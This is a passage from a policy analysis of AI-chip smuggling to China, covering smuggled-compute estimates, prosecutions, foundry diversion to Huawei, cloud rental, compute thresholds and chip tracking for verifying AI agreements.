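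Epoch AI's diversion model starts from twelve alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived, it counts only part of the two largest cases and reduces the whole list by about a fifth. It then raises the estimate because a lot of smuggling is never discovered, using a detection rate, which is the share of smuggled compute that journalists or the authorities eventually find.

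A rough calculation shows how much the total depends on the detection rate. Using the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of the two largest cases gives about 191,000, and reducing that by a fifth leaves 153,000. Dividing this by the detection rate gives the total.

| Detection rate | H100-equivalents smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full diversion model gives a median of about 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can account for most of that range.

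Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%), based partly on estimates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. New prosecutions won't necessarily raise the estimated total of smuggled chips, because if they involve chips the model had already counted as undetected, only the detection rate goes up.

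This detection rate also differs from p in the inspection games, which is the chance that a check stops a load. Epoch AI's rate includes smugglers whom investigators identified long after the chips had arrived, and its list leaves out shipments that are known to have failed. If most discoveries come too late to stop a load, an analyst who used 25% for p would greatly overstate the chance that a check stops one.

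The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors claiming to sell banned chips, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, each usually selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scales up the result because it thinks about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these sellers. The median estimate is 700,000, and the interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million is even wider because the volume per seller could vary almost sixtyfold.

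Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging their random draws, with more weight on diversion. The combined interval is narrower than either of the original intervals, and its lower end is higher than both of theirs. That would be justified if the two models' errors were independent, but the models share several cases and rely on some of the same reporting, so the combined interval is probably too narrow.

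Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended their figures to 2025.

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
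| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Differences in the number and type of chips each account for about half of the gap in compute. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newer models, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which made up roughly half of its estimated total for 2025. The similar results are weak confirmation, however, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI's resale model is also partly based on it.

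### The four stages of smuggling

Harithas mapped four stages of chip smuggling for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The first is procurement, in which the smuggler gets chips from a lawful seller, often through a buyer who looks entitled to them. The smuggler then evades customs controls, for example by describing the chips as something else. The third stage is exit from a port, when cargo can leave its declared route. The last is transshipment, which hides the final destination by sending the goods through another country.

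Harithas lists 11 tactics across these stages and argues that officials underestimate smuggling because they overlook how well the tactics work together. This is the same multiplication of chances as in the detector models, viewed from the smuggler's side. A careful inspector may see through a false label, but has little reason to open the box if a shell company is sending it to a country for which no licence is required.

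A group of linked prosecutions in Houston, Texas, covers all four stages. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million of the funding came by wire transfer from China.

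In *Criminal Complaint*, O'Neill (2025), a special agent at BIS, alleges that Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, hired workers in New Jersey warehouses to cover Nvidia's labels before export. The new labels named Sandkyan, apparently an invented company. According to the complaint, export filings described the goods as adapters that needed no licence. Nobody had heard of the exporter at its address, a co-working space in Colorado, and the declared destination was an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. Shipping records show that chips bought by the Houston company reached China through Singapore and Malaysia.

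The false filings began in March 2025. In May, agents learned that one of the warehouses held pallets of Nvidia chips. An undercover agent who spoke Mandarin went in and asked a worker why they were changing the labels, and the worker said it was for "export purposes". The next day, BIS detained more than $30 million of goods. Members of the smugglers' group chat then asked the worker for surveillance footage and the licence plates of the vehicles that had taken the chips. Allain's simulated smuggler also learned from losing a load, but more slowly and with less information.

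**Janford Realtor**, a Florida company, allegedly bought chips for export to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Despite its name, the company had never taken part in a property deal. Its supplier owned an Alabama electronics firm that, according to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes as licensed to sell Nvidia chips. Two shipments delivered 400 A100 chips, an older model. Law enforcement stopped two more, which contained ten supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips.

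**Super Micro.** The largest case has a simpler route. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for itself. The servers allegedly went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

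Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The only deliveries to China that prosecutors put a figure on were worth at least $510 million and took place over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled, and Epoch AI's model assumes that between half and all of it reached China.

Liaw and Chang allegedly had to deceive their own employer's compliance team as well as the government. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the team counted 2,107 servers at Company-1 in August 2025. Prosecutors say these were dummies and the real servers had already gone to China. That December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun allegedly posed as a law firm's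 assistant during the inspection and answered the officials' questions.

Super Micro is not a defendant and told Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters that it had cooperated with investigators. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

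Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, so Epoch AI's model allows for anything from none to all of the missing chips having reached China.

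On 8 December 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. Prosecutors now allege that Liaw and Chang conspired with Shuwei Shao, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Shao runs a Chinese electronics company and works with Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate because Megaspeed reportedly bought from other suppliers. If both cases include some of the same servers, those servers were counted twice and the alleged total is too high.

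Prosecutors in Keelung, a Taiwanese port city, allege that a group tried to send 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips to China. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that one of the accused worked for Nvidia and two for Super Micro. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* reports that 74 of the servers arrived and the authorities intercepted the other 56.

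The next table shows where the cases stood on 8 December 2026. It includes a later arrest in California, which the US Department of Justice announced in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). EconoTimes reported the court dates, and The Wire China reported the not-guilty pleas in the Houston case.

| Case | Guilty pleas | Still only alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | Hsu and Hao Global (October 2025) | Gong and Benlin Yuan, an IT executive, have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial |
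| Janford Realtor | None announced with the charges | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Super Micro and Megaspeed | Sun (October 2026), with sentencing set for September 2027 | Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027; Chang is at large; prosecutors have charged Shao; Megaspeed is not a defendant |
| Keelung | None announced with the charges | Eight or nine people indicted in August 2026 (reports differ) |
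| Greg Lui, California | None announced with the charges | Arrested in October 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million |

### How many seizures could smugglers afford?

Black-market prices roughly indicate how much interception smuggling could withstand and remain profitable. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, servers bought for about $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, the price rose only from $180 million to $230 million.

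Suppose a smuggler pays the normal price, resells at m times that price, and loses a share p of the cargo to seizures. Ignoring other costs and penalties, the smuggler breaks even when

(1 − p)m = 1, or p = 1 − 1/m.

At 1.5 times the normal price, seizing a third of the cargo would wipe out the smugglers' profit. At twice the price, it would take half, and at the five- or six-fold prices that Ferreira reported in 2026, more than 80%. A crackdown that makes chips scarcer raises their price, so the remaining smugglers can lose more of their cargo and still profit. Bribes, middlemen's fees and other costs lower the share that would have to be seized.

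The Keelung group allegedly lost 56 of its 130 servers (43%) to seizures. Prosecutors put its profit on the other 74 at more than $21.2 million, or about $286,000 each. The seizures would have cancelled out that profit if the group bore the full loss and the seized servers had cost it more than about $380,000 each. But buyers in China sent money in advance in the Houston and Janford cases, so some of the loss from seizures may fall on buyers rather than smugglers.

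The authorities also stopped two of Janford's four shipments. We can't use these figures as typical interception rates, because they come from groups that the authorities caught and leave out the groups they never noticed, which had no shipments stopped.

The other deterrent is prison. Conspiring to violate the main export control law carries up to 20 years, but actual sentences can be much shorter. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. Under the earlier deterrence formula, a penalty that small compared with the profit would deter smuggling only if the chance of getting caught were high.

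### Did the H20 ban increase smuggling?

The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier US rules. Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export it. The US lifted the restriction in July, so those three months are a rough natural experiment in how buyers respond when a legal supply disappears.

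The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in China during the ban. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. One seller, Gate of the Era, made about $400 million of these sales. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when the US lifted the ban. This fits the cost model, in which an evader uses an expensive route only while a cheaper one is closed.

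The $1 billion in sales after the ban is limited evidence that the ban increased smuggling. There is no similar count for the months before the ban, so the figure doesn't show how much sales rose. Epoch AI's estimates imply that smugglers moved about 52,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024, before the ban, though that figure includes undetected smuggling. Buyers also weren't mainly replacing the H20. The most popular smuggled chip was the B200, a much more powerful model that was just becoming available and that they would have wanted even without the ban.

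Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling in 2025 can't settle the question either. Because of the *Financial Times* report, its model raises the upper limit on what one seller could move during the ban from about 12,000 chips a year to 40,000. Some of the estimated increase between 2024 and 2025 therefore comes from that assumption. The end of the ban isn't a clear test, because China itself soon restricted H20 imports and nobody knows whether the grey market recovered.

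The timing of the Super Micro shipments is more informative about supply, because it suggests that a smuggling route had spare capacity in the flow model's sense. If the allegations are true, Company-1 sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China within weeks of the ban, using a route it had been building since 2024. A new restriction can therefore push buyers towards smugglers faster than an agency can hire inspectors, so the agency would do better to add checks before the restriction takes effect.

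A rule change can also end smuggling by making the trade legal. The Wire China notes that many of the chips in the Houston case were a model that the US government decided to allow on the same day prosecutors announced the charges.

### What the cases change in the models

The flow model works best against a few large intermediaries, and the known cases seem to support using it that way. Super Micro's customer and Megaspeed account for about 89% of the compute in Epoch AI's twelve cases, while the smallest case involved a student with six chips. But large cases may be easier to find. If Epoch AI's median is right and no other smuggler of that size is operating, the two would account for at most 38% of all smuggling. The inspector should still start with the big buyers, because catching one would stop so much smuggling, but the rest of the trade may look more like the earlier example with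 twenty resellers.

Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, and US officials can carry out checks there only with the Chinese government's cooperation. The dozens of sellers journalists found are therefore useful for estimating volume but poor places for checks. The inspector does better to look for a network cut outside China, where fewer people may control the trade, though journalists couldn't tell how much of the sellers' stock came from a few big schemes.

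Judging by the Megaspeed allegations, the example network is also missing an arc. In the network, the cloud operator supplies the restricted user only with computing time, but an operator can also ship servers to that user. An audit of customers' accounts would miss these shipments, so the inspector would also need to count the hardware.

A count is only useful if the inspector can tell real servers from fake ones. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 50% chance that a buyer is diverting servers, and that a diverter would pass an inspection 20% of the time. If honest buyers always pass, a successful inspection should lower the agency's suspicion to 17%. But if diverters can stage the inspection well enough to pass 90% of the time, the suspicion should fall only to 47%. An agency that hasn't considered staging will come away far too confident and may approve more sales. (These figures are invented.)

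Large orders can attract checks and still go through. Epoch AI counts 2,400 chips sold by a broker who called himself William. The order was so large that Nvidia required an on-site inspection to confirm that the equipment had been properly installed.

The cases also suggest that insiders are more common than the earlier example assumed. That example gave a 10% chance that an insider could defeat every check, and moving one sensor out of the insider's reach cut the evader's chance of success from 33% to 27%. In Epoch AI's list, half of the alleged compute passed through the Super Micro scheme, which involved a co-founder inside the company. If the chance of an insider were 50%, moving the sensor would cut the evader's chance of success from 63% to 33%. At least for large shipments, a check's independence from the seller may matter more than its quality.

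Several of the routes were also lawful, or looked lawful, until the last step. In a Los Angeles case described by EconoTimes, shipments left for Malaysia or Singapore with papers that appeared valid, since neither destination required a licence at the time (the Commerce Department has since announced that both will). Janford bought its chips inside the United States. An inspector can't catch this kind of diversion by comparing papers with a licence, because there isn't one.

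Asking whether the buyers could use what they bought would have been more useful. Prosecutors say Company-1 had no capacity to store or run most of the servers it ordered. Janford was nominally a property company but had no property business, and Megaspeed had imported 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find. An inspector could compare a buyer's orders with its capacity before the next delivery, while the seller can still refuse to ship. But honest, fast-growing cloud companies may also buy hardware before they have room for it, so the inspector would need to know how common that is before treating it as a warning sign.

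## Do chip factories and cloud services fit the same network model?

A shipment of servers behaves much as the models assume. It moves from one place to another, and an inspector who stops it on the way keeps the chips from the restricted user. The two ends of the supply chain fit the models less well. A foundry's customer may be acting for someone else, and a cloud operator sells time on chips that never move. Both can be arcs in the network, but some of the rules for those arcs have to change.

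### Why it is cheap to watch a foundry

The chain is narrowest just before the foundry. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The chain then runs through the fewer than 20 plants that make AI chips, the packaging lines that TSMC dominates, and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix is the largest of the three, according to a news report on SemiWiki.

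A check on lithography machines limits where anyone can build an advanced factory, but it doesn't affect who gets the chips from existing factories. For that, an inspector has to look at the foundry's orders.

Monitoring chip plants costs little per chip because there are few plants. Suppose it costs $5 million a year to monitor one site (an invented figure). Covering 20 plants would then cost $100 million a year, or $20 a chip if the plants made 5 million chips. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Monitoring all of them at $5 million each would cost between $1.7 billion and $6.6 billion a year. Only a minority hold AI chips, but nobody has a full list of those that do. The $20 figure applies only to plants outside China, because the inspector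 can't enter Chinese plants.

A foundry receives the full design, so it knows what it is making. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that until November 2026, TSMC could check the computing power of certain Chinese designs to see whether US controls covered them. But a design doesn't show who drew it or who will end up with the chips.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

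In 2020, the United States cut the Chinese technology company Huawei off from TSMC's advanced processes. Four years later, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and traced its main chip to one of TSMC's 7-nanometre processes, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*.

TSMC had made a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TechSpot's *TSMC could face over $1 billion fine for violating Huawei export ban* cites a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which presented it to TSMC as its own. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* notes that Sophgo was not on the US restricted list that covered Huawei. Searching that list for Sophgo's name would therefore have found no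 match.

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million of these chips, known as dies before packaging. But SemiWiki quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis as putting the number at about 2.9 million, from roughly $500 million worth of wafers. That works out to only about $170 a die.

Huawei's next model, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so 2 million dies would make a million processors. CSIS's industry sources say about a quarter fail during packaging, which would leave 750,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* rates 650,000 of these processors at about 499,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the dies would supply about 580,000 H100-equivalents, or 830,000 if Patel's figure is right. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. One customer's orders may therefore have supplied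 about as much compute as smuggling did.

That comparison probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because ChinaTalk rates them by peak speed. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C was about 60% as fast as an H100 at running finished models and unattractive for training new ones. At 60%, the dies would amount to between 450,000 and 650,000 H100-equivalents.

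TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery, but Huawei already had the dies. A year later, TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in the newer 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

An agency could buy and open such processors regularly, which would be a cheap way to learn whether the foundry's checks work. It would be a poor way to stop an order. If a front company took 100,000 dies a month, and each took six months to appear in a product on sale, 600,000 would leave the foundry before anyone could find the first one. (These figures are invented.)

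The inspector also has to rely on a foundry that profits from the order. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. If the foundry keeps a share g of the order's value as profit, it gains on average from accepting a suspicious order unless the chance of the maximum fine is above g/2. For a foundry that keeps 40%, that chance would have to be above 20%.

### What the case means for the front-company route

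In the example, the front company can carry only 100 thousand H100-equivalents a year, the least of the three routes, so the models that count quantity gave it low priority. The Huawei case suggests that this figure may be far too low. If the route could carry 250 thousand, an inspector with one check should close it, which would leave 350 thousand on the other two routes, compared with 400 thousand if the inspector closed the cloud route instead. At that capacity, a single team choosing at random should make 49% of its visits to the front company instead of 8%.

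A list of banned customers makes this route only slightly more difficult, because the evader can order through a company that isn't on the list. A list of approved customers makes it much more difficult, because the evader has to recruit a firm that is already approved. The United States moved to an approved list for advanced chips in January 2025. CSIS warns that an approved firm might still be tempted to order chips for Huawei. An approved list also burdens honest new chip designers, who need approval before they can order anything.

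Chip production also departs from the flow model, in which routes are substitutes and closing one leaves the others open. A processor needs both dies and memory, so if a front company can get dies for 100,000 H100-equivalents but memory for only 60,000, its route can carry only 60,000. An analyst can represent this by setting the route's capacity to the smaller of the two supplies. An inspector who cut off the memory would close the route without having to find the front company.

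The United States tried to cut off Huawei's memory supply, but too slowly. News of the planned ban leaked in August 2024, and the ban took effect in December. CSIS's sources say Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung. Patel still expected China to run short of memory eventually, so the stockpile may have only delayed the shortage's effect on production.

### How renting differs from smuggling

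Chinese companies could legally rent computing time, even inside the United States, when Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, described the practice in May. (A rule issued in November now restricts chip exports to some of the foreign data centres involved, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).)

Tan gives the examples of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent, a Chinese technology company that agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. More recently, the *Financial Times* reported that Nscale, a British cloud company, had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers (relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, 2026).

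Renting helps an inspector because the operator can cut a customer off at any time and its bills already record how many chip-hours each customer used. The main disadvantage is that a customer can split its work among several operators and use a different name with each. Tan adds that shell companies can hide who owns an account, and private networks can hide where its users are.

### How much do Chinese firms rent?

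The cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, and outside estimates vary widely. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigns a range of sizes to each overseas cluster that Chinese firms reportedly use, then raises the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The most important uncertainty is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

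King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets an upper and a lower limit on how much Chinese firms rent. Chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025. King subtracts sales to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out, and capacity that leading US laboratories use. This leaves an upper limit of about 9 million that Chinese firms could in theory rent. The lower limit of 670,000 comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably near it.

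Renting is therefore probably at least as large a source of compute as smuggling. The two estimates only weakly support each other because both depend on press reports of the same market. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for all of China's compute agrees with a separate estimate based on demand, but that agreement doesn't show how much of the total is rented.

Signals take time to travel to these distant chips, but the delay seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle to large-scale training, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other. ChinaTalk cites the delay in doubting that Chinese firms can use the chips this way, but Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

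The US government may not know much more than the analysts do. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), a US agency was still mapping the rentals in August 2026.

### Putting time limits into the model

The flow-over-time model represents storage with an arc from each period to the next. A diverted chip has such an arc because its new owner can use it again next month, but rented computing time does not, because an unused hour cannot be saved for later. An inspector can therefore prevent future use of a rented chip, but not of a diverted chip that has already reached China.

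Suppose a Chinese company rents chips for five years, and an audit at the end of each month has a 5% chance of exposing the company and ending the contract. If h is the chance of exposure each month and N is the number of months, the customer can expect to use the chips for

(1 − (1 − h)ᴺ)/h = (1 − 0.95⁶⁰)/0.05 ≈ 19 months.

A diverted chip that lasted five years would provide all 60 months of computing, even if investigators traced it later. A border check would have to stop 68% of diverted chips before delivery to reduce the average to 19 months. So a weak check that an agency can repeat may prevent as much computing as a strong one that it can use only once.

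The time it takes to discover a violation can also change which route to close. In the example, the reseller delivers 150 thousand H100-equivalents at the start of each year, and the cloud operator rents out 200 thousand at a time. Over three years, the reseller route provides 150 + 300 + 450 = 900 thousand years of H100 use, and the cloud route 600 thousand. The table shows how much of this use the inspector prevents by closing each route.

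| When the inspector closes the route | Use prevented, reseller (thousand years) | Use prevented, cloud (thousand years) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 600 |
| After one year | 450 | 400 |
| After two years | 150 | 200 |

An inspector who can find violations within a year should concentrate on the reseller. If finding them takes two years, as it easily could given how long the smuggling cases have taken, the cloud operator is the better target.

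Existing contracts complicate this. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that Chinese companies rushed to rent foreign capacity in November 2026 because they expected new restrictions. This resembles stockpiling, but a contract protects the customer only if the government allows it to continue. Tan reports that many contracts in Southeast Asia last five to seven years, so a rule that exempted existing contracts could take that long to have its full effect.

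Cutting off access is also less useful against a customer who is training a model, because the customer can keep the result. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Under the monthly audits described above, a two-month training run would have a 95% chance of finishing. To stop it, the operator would have to identify the customer before the run began or very soon after.

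### Thresholds and false identities

Checking every cloud customer would be expensive and mostly pointless. In 2023, Heim and Egan proposed that operators verify the identity of any customer whose use reaches 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which a US executive order then required developers to report training runs. Operators could set warnings at 50% and 80% of that threshold. Few customers would come near it, because reaching it would take about 48,000 H100s running for 60 days and cost at least $350 million.

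If a B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk assumes, Tencent's 15,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 77 days of continuous training, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would take about 500 days. A threshold this high would let INF Tech train for more than a year before anyone had to identify it.

A customer can avoid the threshold by splitting the work across accounts. If the threshold is T and the total work is W, the customer needs more than W/T accounts. In the example, if T is 60 thousand, four accounts of 50 thousand each can carry the cloud route's full 200 thousand without triggering a check. On the network, each account is a separate arc with a capacity just below T, and the evader can easily add more.

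The analyst can fix this by applying the threshold to the owner instead of the account. This means adding a node for the owner, which the flow from all four accounts passes through, and limiting the flow through that node to T. The evader then gets at most 60 thousand without a check, however many accounts it opens.

To do this, operators need to know which accounts belong together. Heim and Egan suggest collecting the names of each customer's owners and key staff. They also suggest that operators compare lists of their near-threshold customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows each side only the entries on both lists.

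Some false identities will still get through, so it is important that operators follow up the ones they catch. Suppose each of the four accounts has a 20% chance of exposure. If operators close only the accounts they expose, the evader keeps 160 thousand on average. If they link their records so that one exposure leads them to the other three accounts, the evader has a 41% chance of keeping all 200 thousand and otherwise keeps nothing. The average falls to 82 thousand, about half as much, even though each identity check is no better than before.

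Training a model is harder to split across data centres than running a finished one, because training usually needs thousands of chips with fast connections in one cluster. Copies of a finished model can run in separate data centres. An operator may be able to tell the two apart without reading the customer's data, because training produces heavy traffic between chips and little with the outside world, while a model in public use sends a steady stream of replies to many addresses.

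Technical progress could weaken this advantage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better distributed training methods could let several sites with about 5,000 chips each work together on a large run. The threshold would then have to fall, so more lawful customers would face checks.

### Comparing the checks

| | Foundry | Shipment | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
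| **Coverage** | All new chips from that foundry, but none already sold | Only the routes under inspection | Only operators that follow the rules |
| **Cost to lawful users** | Delay or refusal, with few other foundries to turn to | Delay and paperwork for each shipment | Identity checks and some loss of privacy |
| **What an inspector can observe** | The design, the quantity and the stated customer | The papers, the goods and the stated buyer | The account holder and the amount of use |
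| **Reversibility** | None once the dies leave | Possible until delivery | Possible at any time, except for models already trained |

The foundry is the best place to count chips, and the cloud is the best place to correct mistakes. Shipment checks are worse for both but still necessary, because a chip can leave the foundry legally and never reach a cloud operator that keeps honest records.

The example leaves out a gap in cloud checks. Tan points out that BIS can attach conditions to chips it licenses for foreign data centres, but has limited power over rentals inside the United States, because selling chips to an American data centre is not an export. A check on foreign operators alone could push Chinese customers towards American ones. The cloud route is therefore two parallel routes, and the inspector needs a check on each.

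The cost to lawful users depends mostly on the compute threshold. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial crime checks cost banks and other firms in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022, but those checks cover every customer. A high threshold would affect only a few companies, all with large budgets. Tan is more worried that the burden would lead foreign data centres to buy Chinese chips instead, although Chinese suppliers currently have few to export.

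An inspector that closes the cloud route also loses information. US intelligence agencies can legally collect data on foreign customers from American cloud providers, so they may learn from rentals what Chinese developers are working on. Tan treats how valuable this information is as an open question. If it is very valuable, it may be better for an agency to record rentals for a while before restricting them, since it can cut off access later.

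### Following chips from factory to data centre

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site, compare the total with the factory's records, and install cameras to make sure no chips left. New chips could also report their own locations, but an evader who extracted a chip's private key could fake the report.

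The basic calculation is simple:

missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips in transit − chips at declared sites.

However, small errors matter a great deal. If factories made 10 million chips and the records were 99% accurate, inspectors could lose track of 100,000, enough for a very large training run. They would also struggle to tell theft from bad bookkeeping.

A register of new chips would leave out the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had already sold by the end of 2025. Barnett adds that governments may stockpile chips before tracking begins or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. For export controls, the register also could not track chips past the Chinese border, so it could show that a chip was missing but not where it had gone.

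Even an incomplete chip count can help inspectors search for hidden sites, because a hidden site can't hold more chips than are missing or were never registered. If that total is 5,000, inspectors don't need to look for a secret power supply big enough for 100,000.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check for undeclared computing. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues conclude that an evader could probably get around the technical methods until researchers have developed them much further.

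If each of the six had a 30% chance (an invented figure) of exposing a hidden site, and they failed independently, all six together would expose it 88% of the time, and the three that depend on people would expose it 66% of the time. Independence is doubtful here too, because a government that can frighten whistleblowers into silence can also tell staff what to say in interviews.

Some hidden sites would be easier to find during construction than afterwards. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 150 to 200 megawatts. They find that heat from the site would probably be undetectable from above except in shallow, calm water. Listening for the site would work slightly better, but the source of the noise would be hard to identify.

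Building the site would be much more conspicuous. It would require large pressure vessels, which probably only the 14 to 17 countries that can build full-sized submarines could make. It would also need power cables, and only about 60 cable-laying ships exist worldwide, many of them too small for the job. Satellites and ship-tracking data could reveal both kinds of work.

Maintenance would probably deter most evaders anyway. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training a model on 16,384 H100s. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have one every half hour, and technicians couldn't easily reach the equipment. Teague and colleagues therefore think an evader would more likely build underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building, where the construction would also be harder to recognise.

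## What happened when governments closed smuggling routes in the past?

If the models are right, closing a route should move traffic to the next-best route and raise the evader's costs. The effect should be largest at a node that many routes share. Cold War export controls, sanctions on Russia, nuclear smuggling and the cocaine trade all provide evidence on these predictions.

It is hard to tell whether closing a route reduces smuggling or just moves it, because a drop in traffic at one border post doesn't show whether goods are crossing elsewhere. If closing a route removes an amount L and other routes then gain G, the real fall is L − G and the displaced share is G/L. In the example network, closing the cloud route removes 200 thousand H100-equivalents a year and closing the reseller removes 150 thousand. The flow model treats the other routes as already full, so G is zero. If smugglers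 could replace half of what they lost, the real falls would be only 100 and 75 thousand. With half of the reseller's traffic replaced, closing the cloud route would still reduce smuggling more unless over 62.5% of the cloud traffic was replaced.

To measure G, an analyst has to see all the other routes, including new ones. Only the Russian data come close to allowing that.

### How the Soviet Union bought a forbidden machine

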